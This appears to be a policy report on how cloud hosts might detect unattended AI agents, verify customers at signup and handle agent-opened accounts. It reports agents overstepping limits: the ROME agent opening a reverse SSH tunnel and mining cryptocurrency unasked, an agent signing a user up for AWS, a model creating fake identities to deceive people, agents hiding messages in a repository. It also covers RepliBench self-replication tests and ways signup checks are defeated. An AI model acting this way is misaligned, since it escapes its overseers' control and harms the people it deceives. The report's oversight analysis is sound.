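Confidential computing uses features of the processor to encrypt a customer's memory, so that even the host can't read it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents this way, with the loop on protected processors and the model on a protected Nvidia H100. In the paper's tests, Omega performed about as well as an unprotected system. The host still controls the network, so it can see where the traffic goes and when. Omega also doesn't defend against physical measurements like Gargiulo and Kulp's. A host that already stays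 out of customers' servers would therefore lose few of the signals above, though it might lose readings taken by software inside the machine. It would also lose the option to look inside after a complaint.

The same technology could help an honest customer show what it is running. Omega keeps a log of the agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed, and it can produce a signed report of what software is running. Heim and colleagues suggested a similar approach for large training runs, which would let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest.

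### Why "unattended" is harder to detect than "agent"

A host that knows a server runs an agent still doesn't know whether anyone reviews what the agent does, because the review can happen off the server. For example, two customers with identical servers might each run an agent that sends a Telegram message before spending money. One customer reads each message and taps "approve". The other has switched approvals off and receives the messages as notifications. In both cases the host sees a little encrypted traffic to Telegram.

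A customer could also approve everything without reading it. The agent would then be effectively unattended, but no record at the host, at Telegram or on the server would show this.

Researchers have tried to infer human involvement from timing. According to *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), Li measured how regularly agents posted on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A value near zero for this ratio, called the coefficient of variation, means the posts come at regular intervals, which suggests a schedule. Li took irregular gaps as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes looking for a stop-and-go rhythm in which a person issues a command, waits for the result and issues another.

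Either method would be unreliable at a host. An ordinary backup job runs as regularly as an agent on a timer, while an agent that answers email is active only when email arrives, which can be at irregular times. A person may also give an agent a task each morning and never check the work, so evidence of prompting doesn't show that anyone is reviewing it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where software posts jobs for people, warns that even a post made through a programming interface doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, because a person may have used the interface directly or approved the post. The study therefore also looked for bursts of posts, reused templates and automatic reply addresses, the last two of which can be found only by reading the posts.

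Timing can be evidence that an agent is unattended. If a server calls a model every ten seconds, day and night, for three weeks, a person is very unlikely to be reviewing each action. But a slow agent that works only in office hours might also be unattended.

### What a 95% accurate detector would do

Unattended agents are probably a small minority of a host's workloads, which causes trouble even for a good detector. In an invented example, a host has 1,000,000 workloads, of which 2% are unattended agents, and its detector is right 95% of the time, both for agents and for everything else.

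| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended agents | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Everything else | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 68,000 | 932,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 19,000 of the 68,000 flags are correct, or about 28%. If the host suspended every flagged customer, it would cut off 49,000 who hadn't done what the rule targets. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 2,100 of the other workloads, or 0.2%. Rahman and Tajdari achieved a 3.06% false alarm rate on a much easier question, and that rate would produce 30,000 wrong flags here. Heim and colleagues had the same concern about detecting training. The best accuracy in the studies they reviewed was roughly 95%, and they thought a 5% error rate might be too high if hosts had to report customers to a regulator.

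A host could make more of its flags correct by checking only servers that contact a known model provider. Suppose there are 50,000 of these and 18,000 are unattended agents. The same detector, at 95% accuracy, would correctly flag 17,100 and wrongly flag 1,600, so about 91% of flags would be right, but it would miss the 2,000 agents that use a relay or their own model. The other 32,000 servers are chatbots, workflows that use a model, and supervised agents. These are the hardest programs to tell from an unattended agent, and there is no good reason to expect 95% accuracy on them.

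A 28% hit rate is far too low for suspensions, but it may be tolerable if the host only emails the customer to ask what the server does.

### The ROME alarm

In one well-known case, a cloud company's monitoring reacted to an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for agents, on Alibaba Cloud servers. During training, the agent ran commands to work through software tasks, and no person approved each command.

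Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a misconfigured network or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

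In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Because this kind of connection starts inside the network, it gets past a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic, and someone outside can then send commands back through it. The agent also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The team writes that it had not asked for either in any task.

Abuse triggered the alarm, and nothing in it pointed to an agent. A human intruder or an ordinary mining virus would presumably have set off the firewall too. The people who identified the agent had the training logs, which an outside customer would not normally share with its host. The case is still fairly encouraging for a response duty, because the host noticed harmful activity without knowing the cause, and its warning reached people who could find out. It is less help with a declaration duty, because an agent that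 only sent ordinary emails would not set off an alarm.

A host could catch more if customers said beforehand what their software was supposed to do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a promise that an agent will contact only certain destinations. Such a promise could have exposed ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that recorded the destination, but not if it had done so inside a shell command. A host could see the connection in either case, because it crosses the host's network. The promise would not reveal the mining if the GPUs did the work without an unusual connection. It would also fail if an agent misused a permitted destination, as did the OpenAI agents described in the same paper, which passed messages to one another through a software repository they were allowed to use.

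### Asking the customer, or running the loop

Asking customers to declare unattended agents avoids the base-rate problem, because customers usually know whether they are running one. For large training runs, Heim and colleagues proposed that the host verify the customer's identity, ask what the hardware is for, check the answer with an automatic classifier, and follow up when the result is inconclusive. The classifier works for training because training looks different from other work. For agents, the host would mostly have to take the customer's word.

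A host would need to word the question carefully. "Do you use AI?" would include every customer who runs a chatbot. "Does software on this server use a language model to choose actions and carry them out without a person approving each one?" is more precise, but the owner of the trading script might reasonably answer either way. Asking about the account is also more practical than checking each request to a model. Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026) that such requests arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs. Checking each one would also intrude much further on users' privacy.

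A careful company should have answers ready if a host asks about its agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, as Observer reported in December 2026.

A host that provides a managed agent service can tell that a customer is running an agent because the host runs the agent loop itself. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Databricks all sell such services, according to Bodea and colleagues. A Forrester analyst told Observer that Amazon's service, AgentCore, can give an agent its own identity, limit what the agent can reach and record what it does. If approvals also pass through the service, the host can tell whether anyone gave them, but not whether that person read anything before approving.

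This is much better information than any detector could provide, and the customer has agreed to the host having it. A law could require hosts to keep these records for a minimum period, at modest extra cost. But the analyst said that governing agents gets harder outside Amazon's cloud, since large companies run them on several clouds and platforms. A model provider can also see the prompts and replies that pass through it, which the host of a plain server can't.

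Managed services and declarations both depend on the customer's cooperation. Someone with bad intentions can rent a blank server for $12 a month and tick "no" on the declaration. But if a victim or the police later showed that the server had been running an unattended agent, the host could close the account over the false answer, without having to decide whether the agent had broken any other rule.

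## How well do identity checks at signup keep out false accounts?

Closing an account over a false declaration achieves little if the customer can open another under a different name the same afternoon. Whether they can depends on what the host checks at signup. A host might want its checks to stop one determined person, to make thousands of false accounts too expensive, or to record a name that the police can follow up. A check can serve one of these purposes well and the others badly.

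### What each check proves

The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | How people commonly get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Someone can read mail at this address | Free addresses, which programs can open in bulk |
| Phone | Someone can read a text sent to this number | Numbers rented for a single message |
| Payment card | A bank issued the card and has not blocked it | Stolen cards, or prepaid cards with no verified holder |
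| Identity document | The applicant has an image of a plausible document | Forged images, stolen or borrowed documents |
| Face match | A face on camera resembles the photo on the document | Synthetic images, or a real person paid to take the check |
| Company records | A company exists and has certain officers | Shell companies, or a false claim to represent a real one |

Email, phone and card checks show only that the applicant controls the address, number or card. They can still lead to a person if another business has already checked that person's identity, as a bank normally does before it issues a card. A phone number is much less useful for tracing someone in a country where shops sell SIM cards without asking for identification.

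How well a document check works depends heavily on what the host compares the document with. A careful forgery can pass if the host looks only at the image. If the host can query the issuing authority's register, an invented person should fail, but a stolen identity, which the face match is meant to catch, may still pass.

None of these checks shows who will use the account afterwards. Someone can pass all of them honestly and then sell the login, and the buyer doesn't have to get past any check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes shops that advertise ready-made accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). One wholesaler of TikTok accounts has a separate category for accounts that have already passed China's real-name verification.

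### PurpleUrchin and free computing

Ordinary scripts could pass the weakest signup checks well before language models could fill in a form. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a South African group that mined cryptocurrency on cloud services' free trials and free accounts. Each free account earns very little, so the group needed many. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku, a service that runs customers' web applications. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five accounts a minute at GitHub, where programmers store and test code, which would come to between 4,300 and 7,200 a day if sustained.

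The GitHub signup worked roughly like this:

1. A program opened a browser and filled in the form by imitating a keyboard and mouse.
2. GitHub displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The applicant had to pick out the picture of a spiral galaxy, and the group's program did so by comparing a simple colour statistic for each picture.
3. GitHub emailed a code, and another script read it from the inbox.
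4. The program created an access token for the new account and passed it to the software that set up the mining.

Some services had also taken card details. Unit 42 found unpaid bills on several accounts, one of the largest for $190, and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards. Computer Weekly cites an estimate by Sysdig, another security company, that each free account costs GitHub $15 a month.

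Unit 42 got its numbers from more than 250 GB of the group's own files, which is good evidence that the accounts existed. But Unit 42 saw only part of the operation and did not measure how long the accounts lasted. The campaign shows that email checks and simple puzzles barely slow mass signup. The campaign is weaker evidence about paid servers, because a service that gives away computing has a commercial reason to keep signup easy.

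### Storm-1152 and the trade in accounts

Most people who want false accounts can buy them. A group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152 sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts and tools for getting past other companies' checks. According to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, the group created about 750 million accounts for sale, and its buyers included gangs involved in ransomware and extortion.

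In March 2023, a large Microsoft customer suffered outages when people used fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail addresses to sign up for its free trials in bulk. The customer then blocked all new signups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which must have turned away many honest people. A host that relies on an email check also depends on how carefully the email company screens its users.

On 7 December 2023, Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in New York to seize the group's infrastructure in the United States and take its websites offline. Signup traffic at Microsoft immediately fell by about 60%, which closely matched the share of signups that Microsoft and its partners later identified as abusive. One of Microsoft's lawyers says the group's activity stayed near zero for quite some time. The group then returned with a new site, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024.

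These figures all come from Microsoft, which had good reason to present its lawsuit as a success and gives no figure for how far signups later recovered. Still, a 60% drop after action against one seller suggests that a few suppliers accounted for much of the abuse. Pursuing those suppliers may prevent more false signups than making every customer solve a harder puzzle.

### What a phone check costs to defeat

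*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a University of Cambridge index that tracks the daily price of getting past a text-message check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The sellers run banks of SIM cards or virtual numbers. A buyer enters one of these numbers in a signup form, and the seller passes on the code that arrives.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

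| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also varied by platform, averaging $0.12 worldwide for Amazon and $0.11 for LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The platforms are mostly social networks, shops and apps, and the price for a hosting provider might be higher or lower. There is no obvious reason to expect a large difference, though, since a seller can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms.

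When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large seller and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attribute much of the gap to the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms now block them, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

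The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Regulation can therefore make a phone check more expensive to defeat. If the rules explain most of the gap between the UK and Japan, they can raise the price by a factor of nearly 50. But a host benefits only if it requires numbers from the stricter countries, because an evader who can use a number from anywhere will buy the cheapest.

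Governments have also acted against the sellers. Britain passed a ban on SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though some still operated from Russia and sold numbers from other countries.

### Denmark's domain registry

The best evidence that identity checks can work comes from domain name registries, each of which keeps the list of all names with a particular ending, such as .dk for Denmark. Like hosting providers, registries sell a cheap service to a very large number of customers and don't normally look at what customers do with it.

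Danish law has required holders of .dk names to give accurate details since 2014, according to NJORD Law Firm (2021). Scam shops, which looked like ordinary web shops but sold counterfeit goods, still became more common. DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018), a presentation by the foundation responsible for .dk, puts them at 6.73% of all .dk web shops before the registry tightened its checks. The legal requirement had been in force for more than three years by then, so it can't alone explain the later change in that share.

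From November 2017, the registry verified identities much more strictly:

1. A Danish applicant logs in with the national electronic ID, then called NemID and now MitID. Punktum dk's *April 2024* (2024), from the registry under its present name, explains that it uses the login to look the applicant up in the national population or company register.
2. A foreign applicant gets a risk score, based partly on patterns from more than 2,000 earlier seizures of .dk names.
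3. If the score shows no risk, the name works immediately. If the risk is low, the name works but the applicant has 30 days to send proof of identity. If the risk is high, the applicant must send proof before the name works at all.
4. The registry deletes the name of anyone who doesn't provide valid proof.

The .dk registry also applied the checks to existing customers, and by June 2018 it had removed 3,816 domain names for lack of documentation. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that 475 suspected scam shops remained in March 2018, and about 50 after the registry again tightened its checks on foreigners. Those 50 made up 0.12% of .dk web shops, a share about 98% lower than the original.

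The checks probably don't explain the whole fall in suspicious shops, because Danish police were getting court orders to seize scam shops' names in the same period. But the registry removed thousands of names on its own authority because nobody would show who owned them, so the seizures are unlikely to explain most of the fall. The study behind the figures was also prepared for DIFO itself, and it counted shops that looked suspicious, not only those proven fraudulent.

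The scammers may have moved to domains other than .dk. Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain* reports that Danish telecom companies were blocking 3,578 domain names under court orders in 2025. Only 7 of these ended in .dk, while 1,009 ended in .com. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the blocks concern copyright or gambling and Danish authorities can have a .dk name suspended without involving the telecom companies. It still suggests that many sites that Danish courts want to keep from Danes don't need a .dk name.

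Few of the scammers seem to have tried to pass the check. DIFO mentions only four customers whose documents the registry rejected, and most of the others apparently never replied. The Danish result therefore supports the claim that checks deter people who need many cheap registrations, but it is little evidence of how well checks would work against someone with a good forgery.

People evading identity checks would also switch hosts more readily than they left the Danish registry. A scam shop that targets Danes benefits from a .dk name because Danish shoppers trust it. An unattended agent usually gains nothing from a Danish server, so its operator can pick a host with lighter checks. Most hosts also could not copy the strongest part of the Danish system, the check against a national electronic ID. An American host, for example, has no such ID through which it could check every American applicant.

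The improvement has lasted, by the registry's own count. In 2025 the registry had about 1.3 million names and contacted 953 holders about suspected or confirmed abuse. It suspended 12 names after complaints, 9 of them because the holder's contact details were inaccurate.

### The European duty on domain holders

The European Union has since extended part of this more widely through NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that requires domain registries to better identify who holds each name. *The impact of NIS2 on .de and .dk domains*, a guide from the domain seller Oxxa, says that contact details must be complete, current and verifiable, and that registries will check existing names as well as new ones. Punktum dk (2026) announced in January that the directive had become part of Danish law and that registrars, the companies that sell .dk names to the public, could now carry out the identity checks.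 OpenSRS's *DK NIS2* warns that holders who don't meet the new requirements may lose their names.

Since June 2026, anyone who looks up a .dk name in Denmark's registry can see whether its holder has passed an identity check, according to Punktum dk's *Nu viser vi id-status på registranter af .dk-domænenavne* (2026).

The EU's NIS2 directive sets security duties for cloud and data centre companies, but its duty to verify customer details covers only domain names. A company that sells both domain names and hosting may have to check who buys a domain name but not who rents the server behind it. A European identification duty for hosts could extend the existing rule, and many hosts that also sell domain names would already have some of the systems they need.

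### Can an AI agent pass the checks itself?

So far the evaders have been people, or scripts that people wrote for one particular form. *RepliBench*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tested whether AI agents could do such things themselves. It measured the skills a model would need to spread across the internet on its own: getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of its own parameters, installing that copy on new machines and keeping it there. The paper has 86 tasks in 20 families and reports results for five models.

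Two of the task families concern signup. In one, the agent had to open an AWS account and pass the email and text-message checks. In the other, it had to pass a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system by producing a picture of an invented person's identity card and a matching selfie.

AISI's *RepliBench* announcement says that every model failed the know-your-customer (KYC) task. Many tried to draw the ID card with basic graphics software, with crude results. The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and starting a suitably sized server. So the models of early 2025 could use a hosting account but would have had trouble getting one from a host that required an ID document and a face check.

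AISI didn't expect this to last, since better image generators came out soon after its tests. It also scored the models by whether they succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of that in 15 of the 20 families. This takes less skill than it may seem. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

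1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. For signup this is a sensible measure, because an agent that fails at one host can try another. A host could make it less relevant by limiting repeated attempts from the same address or with the same card.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has newer results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the models were better at the early stages, getting computing and money, than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The 60% figure combines all 11 families, so it doesn't show whether models had learned to pass the KYC task.

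AISI used simulated cloud companies and payment services where it could, and it warns that success on a simplified task may not carry over to the real one. A commercial identity check also covers things the simulations may have left out, such as whether the same face has already appeared under another name.

But these models are now old. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, August 2026) reported that an Anthropic model in an AISI test had created several fake identities on the live internet, without being told to, to deceive real people. Deceiving a person online is different from passing a document check, but it would be unwise to rely on agents still drawing identity cards from scratch. An agent with money could also hire a person online to take the check.

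### What a false account costs to keep

A check can be worth having even if many evaders pass it, provided that it makes false accounts expensive enough. A simple formula gives the cost:

cost per account-day = price per attempt ÷ (pass rate × days until suspension)

As a hypothetical example, if half of all signup attempts pass the identity check, an evader needs two attempts on average for each working account. If each attempt costs $20 and the host suspends the account after 10 days, each account costs an average of $40, or $4 per day of use.

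The table shows real prices for phone verification alongside this invented example. The prices are Cambridge's national averages, and the pass rates come from its Facebook test. The number of days is invented in every row. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) also puts a typical verification below 30 US cents.

| Check | Price per attempt | Pass rate | Days until suspension | Cost per account-day |
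|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented strong check | $20 | 50% | 10 | $4.00 |
| Invented strong check, faster suspension | $20 | 50% | 1 | $40.00 |
| Invented strong check, agent that nobody notices | $20 | 50% | 365 | $0.11 |
| US phone number, poor seller | $0.26 | 21% | 10 | $0.12 |
| US phone number, good seller | $0.26 | 90% | 10 | $0.03 |
| Japanese phone number, good seller | $4.93 | 90% | 10 | $0.55 |

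The phone figures are rough because they assume that sellers charge for failed attempts and that good sellers charge no more than poor ones. But a US phone check still costs much less than renting the cheapest server, at $12 a month, or about $0.40 a day.

Strong checks make it much more expensive to open accounts in bulk. Opening PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts would cost about $38,000 using US phone numbers from a good seller, compared with $5.2 million under the hypothetical strong check. By Sysdig's estimate, a free GitHub account uses about $0.50 worth of computing a day, so paying $4 a day to mine on one would not be worthwhile. Together with the Danish result, this is good reason to think that strong checks can reduce mass signup.

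For someone who wants to run one agent, the same check is a minor expense. At $4 a day, it would cost $1,460 a year, which a person with a serious purpose could afford. If the agent rents a server with eight H100s for about $847 a day, the check adds less than half a percent to that cost. None of the evidence suggests that a signup check will stop a determined evader who needs only a few accounts.

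The formula also shows that suspending accounts twice as fast raises an evader's costs as much as halving the pass rate. For a host with a good abuse team, faster suspension may be the cheaper improvement, and it doesn't burden honest applicants. But the host has to notice something wrong before it can suspend an account. If an agent keeps its account for a year, even the strong check costs its operator only $0.11 a day.

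The formula leaves out some difficulties for the evader. Someone has to move the agent after each suspension, and failed attempts can reveal the evader, as when a platform bans the internet address behind a failed registration. The formula also assumes that a suspended customer can try again on the same terms, which a host can prevent if it knows who the customer is. According to NJORD Law Firm, the Danish registry can suspend all of an offending holder's .dk names, including those unrelated to the offence. A host that linked accounts to verified people could do the same. The evader would then need a new identity as well as a new phone number after every suspension.

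### Whether the name helps afterwards

The evidence that signup checks help to trace offenders is more mixed. Microsoft and its partner Arkose Labs identified three people behind Storm-1152, whom Microsoft publicly named, but they did so through social media pages and payment identifiers. The group had made this easier by publishing video tutorials and offering customer support. The two companies also traced the group's infrastructure to hosts in the United States. A host's payment and login records can be useful in such a case even if the name on the account is false.

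If someone opens an account with a stolen identity, the name leads investigators to the victim. They would then have to rely on other records, such as logins and payment details. A rule that made hosts collect passports but let them delete login records after a week could therefore help investigators less than a rule that made hosts keep login records but didn't require passports. The 2024 Commerce proposal avoided this problem for foreign customers because it would have required hosts to keep payment details and internet addresses along with names.

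Tracing works much better when the customer had no reason to lie. Many people who run unattended agents are ordinary developers who sign up under their own names and pay with their own cards. If one of their agents starts attacking other computers because of a mistake in its instructions, the host can probably find the operator from the billing record, even if it never asked for a passport or a face scan.

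## Can a host refuse an account that an agent opens for itself?

Several large hosts now let coding agents fill in the signup form for developers, so even developers who would give their real names may not fill it in themselves. Under a refusal duty, a host could accept these delegated accounts but would have to refuse accounts that an agent opens for itself, because they have no identified principal. Somebody usually started that agent too, but the host has no way of knowing who.

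Suppose two agents apply to the same host. A web designer told one to put a client's site online and gave it her company card. The other's owner lost track of it months ago, but it still has an email account and a prepaid card. Both enter a name and the emailed code, and both pass the card check. The first account is delegated because the designer asked for the site, but her instruction is in a chat on her laptop, where the host can't see it.

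Some cases fall in between, where the agent has an identifiable principal who didn't authorise the sign-up. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, a software executive, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he never requested.

### Signing up through Stripe

Cloudflare designed its April 2026 signup protocol together with the payment company Stripe. As Cloudflare describes it, a first purchase goes like this:

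1. A person signs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent asks for a catalogue of services and picks one, such as registering a domain name with Cloudflare. Cloudflare calls this stage discovery.
3. For authorisation, Stripe attests to the user's identity. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the person sees a consent screen and grants access. Otherwise Cloudflare opens an account automatically and returns credentials that the agent can use.
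4. For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that it can bill. The agent never sees the card number. If the person hasn't given Stripe a card, the agent asks for one.
5. The agent buys the domain and puts the application online.

A human must accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider by default, so an agent that signed up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month.

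The result is a delegated account with a named principal. The name is only as reliable as Stripe's checks. Cloudflare matches users by email address and mentions no identity document. It also invites any platform with signed-in users to act in Stripe's place. That could include a coding tool that knows its users only by their email addresses. A law that accepted such attestations would have to specify who may give them and what they must check first.

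The protocol is little help in enforcing a declaration duty, because Cloudflare learns that someone used a tool made for agents but not what will run on the account afterwards. A coding agent may open an account for an ordinary web shop, and a person may open one by hand to run an unattended agent.

### Deploying before anyone signs up

Cloudflare removed the signup altogether in June 2026, for programs that stay online for up to an hour. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explain that a login page in a browser is a nuisance for an agent with a developer beside it, but stops a background agent completely. Their alternative works as follows:

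1. The agent tries to put a program online with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, but has no credentials.
2. Wrangler prints a message that tells the agent how to continue with a temporary account.
3. The agent repeats the command with that option. Cloudflare creates an account and the program goes live.
4. Wrangler prints the program's web address and a claim link, which the agent can pass to a person.
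5. The person follows the link, signs in or signs up, and takes over the account. If nobody does this within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

Cloudflare doesn't need anyone's name until step 5. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists the restrictions it relies on instead. An account can have at most one database, of up to 100 MB, and 1,000 static files, and Cloudflare limits how quickly anyone can create new accounts. None of the published restrictions limits which outside addresses the program may contact.

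Wrangler must also solve a puzzle before Cloudflare creates the account. A later version of Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* gives a sample puzzle with 8,000 segments of 2,000 calculations each, or 16 million in total. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so splitting a puzzle among several processors doesn't speed it up. Assuming ten seconds per puzzle, a $12 server could still solve 8,640 a day, one after another, for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Defeating a US phone check costs 26 cents. Cloudflare therefore has to rely almost entirely on its limit on new accounts and its unspecified abuse checks to prevent abuse.

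An agent can also ask for a new temporary account when the old one expires after 60 minutes. With 24 accounts a day, it could keep a program online permanently, though the web address would keep changing and the agent would have to save its data elsewhere. Cloudflare's limit on new accounts may prevent this, but the company doesn't publish the number. Nous Research, which develops the open-source agent Hermes, already gives Hermes instructions for using temporary accounts.

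Anyone who has the claim link can take ownership of the account and become Cloudflare's customer, so the customer isn't necessarily the agent's principal. An agent could post its link on a public forum and let a stranger claim the account. Ronald Simons, a company founder quoted by InfoQ (2026), accepts that temporary credentials solve the immediate problem of deployment, but asks who will own agents' infrastructure and be responsible for it over time.

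### AWS without a card

AWS announced a simpler signup on 16 September 2026 and is offering it to a limited number of new customers. According to AWS, the customer chooses an existing login, such as one from Google or GitHub, then enters a name, an emailed code, a password and contact details. AWS may also ask for payment details, and then holds a dollar on the card for three to five days. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* reports that most new customers don't need a card and that they start with $100 of credit.

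The credit lasts for up to six months, according to *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026). DigitalOcean charges $12 a month for a small server, so $100 would cover eight months there. If AWS's prices are similar, someone could run an API setup for the whole free period and pay only for the model.

Ganglani also reports a demonstration by an AWS employee in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, opened an account after a single prompt. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside tools. Ganglani counts one human approval in the process. An agent could perhaps do without that approval if it controlled a browser with a Google login and could read the matching inbox. AWS would receive the same information whether the login belonged to the agent's principal or the agent had created it for itself.

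Customers who move to the paid plan add a payment method and can set a monthly spending limit of $20 or more. AWS pauses the project when it reaches that limit. Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that hosts should apply such limits unless the customer opts out, because agents make it so easy to start things that cost money. He wants to protect customers from surprise bills, but a hard limit would also restrict an agent that nobody authorised.

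Akamai also markets to agent developers and offers new customers $100 of credit, but the offer still requires a valid payment method and excludes GPUs.

### How the products compare with the four duties

| Product | Identification | Declaration | Refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare through Stripe | Partly met; Stripe vouches for the user | Not met | Met, if the law accepts Stripe's word | Cloudflare has a user to contact and can close the account |
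| Cloudflare temporary account, unclaimed | Breached | Not met | Breached, unless the law allows limited anonymous access | Cloudflare can delete the account but may have nobody to contact |
| Cloudflare temporary account, claimed | Weakly met, by a login | Not met | Uncertain; the claimant may not be the principal | As for an ordinary account |
| AWS's new signup | Weakly met, by an outside login and an email address | Not met | Uncertain; AWS can't tell whose login it is | AWS can pause the project and write to the customer |

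No product in the table meets the declaration duty, though the hosts could easily add the question. Temporary accounts complicate the response duty. Automatic deletion stops a harmful program within an hour even if nobody complains, but it destroys the program. If the police asked Cloudflare the next day to preserve it, they would be too late unless Cloudflare had kept a copy.

### What the hosts' own terms require

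Hosts already write their contracts on the assumption that there is a person or company behind every account. AWS's customer agreement has long required customers to be legally able to enter into contracts, which software is not. It also makes the customer responsible for what happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it, so a customer in Posta's position might find it hard to deny responsibility for the agent's choices.

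An agent can still make a contract on someone's behalf. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software took part in making it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. If an agent opens an account for itself, the host can't identify that person, so it can close the account but can't sue anyone for an unpaid bill.

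Cloudflare applies two standards for accepting the terms of its temporary accounts. When an agent uses Wrangler, the tool prints a notice that continuing means accepting the terms, and the agent can continue without showing the notice to anyone. When a platform creates temporary accounts for its users, Cloudflare requires the platform to get each user's acceptance first.

GitHub's terms come close to requiring it to refuse such accounts, since they say that a human, not a bot, must create each one. A person may set up a "machine account" for software, but must accept the terms for it and take responsibility for what it does. Scripts run by the PurpleUrchin cryptomining campaign still opened GitHub accounts in bulk. Such a clause gives a host a simple reason to close an account that a bot registered, but the host must still detect the account by other means.

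Ellison (2026), in *Cloudways Bets That Enterprises Will Pay to Rehabilitate the Agent*, writes that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon blacklisted OpenClaw in February 2026, after an agent deleted hundreds of emails from a Meta director's inbox, but cites no customer contract. AWS's acceptable use policy of July 2021 forbids fraud, attacks on other systems and unsolicited mass email, but doesn't mention AI agents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell services for running agents, so any bans more likely apply to the companies' own staff than to customers. DigitalOcean's subsidiary Cloudways began selling managed hosting for OpenClaw and Hermes on 17 August 2026, at a promotional price of $4.99 a month.

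### Three ways to write a refusal rule

A government could forbid all signups by software, require a verified principal to authorise the agent, or allow anonymous access within tight limits. The table shows how each rule would apply to a coding agent that works overnight for a known developer, and to an agent with no identified principal.

| Rule | Overnight coding agent | Agent with no identified principal |
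|---|---|---|
| No signup by software | Has to wait until the developer wakes up | Fills in the form meant for people |
| A verified principal must authorise the agent | Signs up, if the developer has arranged it beforehand | Needs a false identity or a willing sponsor |
| Anonymous access within limits | Publishes a test version, which the developer can claim | Gets the same short access, and tries again when it ends |

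The ban is easy to write, but it would mostly affect people who obey it, because an agent can get around it by behaving like a person in a browser. It would forbid both of Cloudflare's products and AWS's agent signup, even though there may be a known person behind each account. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an agent that gets stuck at a login may deploy elsewhere, so strict hosts would probably lose customers to hosts in other countries. The industry is also moving away from such a ban. Haranas reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (30 November 2026) that agents could now buy programs in AWS's software shop.

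An honest developer could comply with a rule about principals in one setup session. She might authorise her agent to open accounts at three named hosts and spend up to $50 a month, and it could then work all night without her. AWS already uses a similar arrangement for small payments by agents. Users must explicitly authorise an agent before it can draw on a wallet, and each session has a spending limit, according to Verdict's *AWS taps Coinbase and Stripe to enable USDC micropayments for AI agents*.

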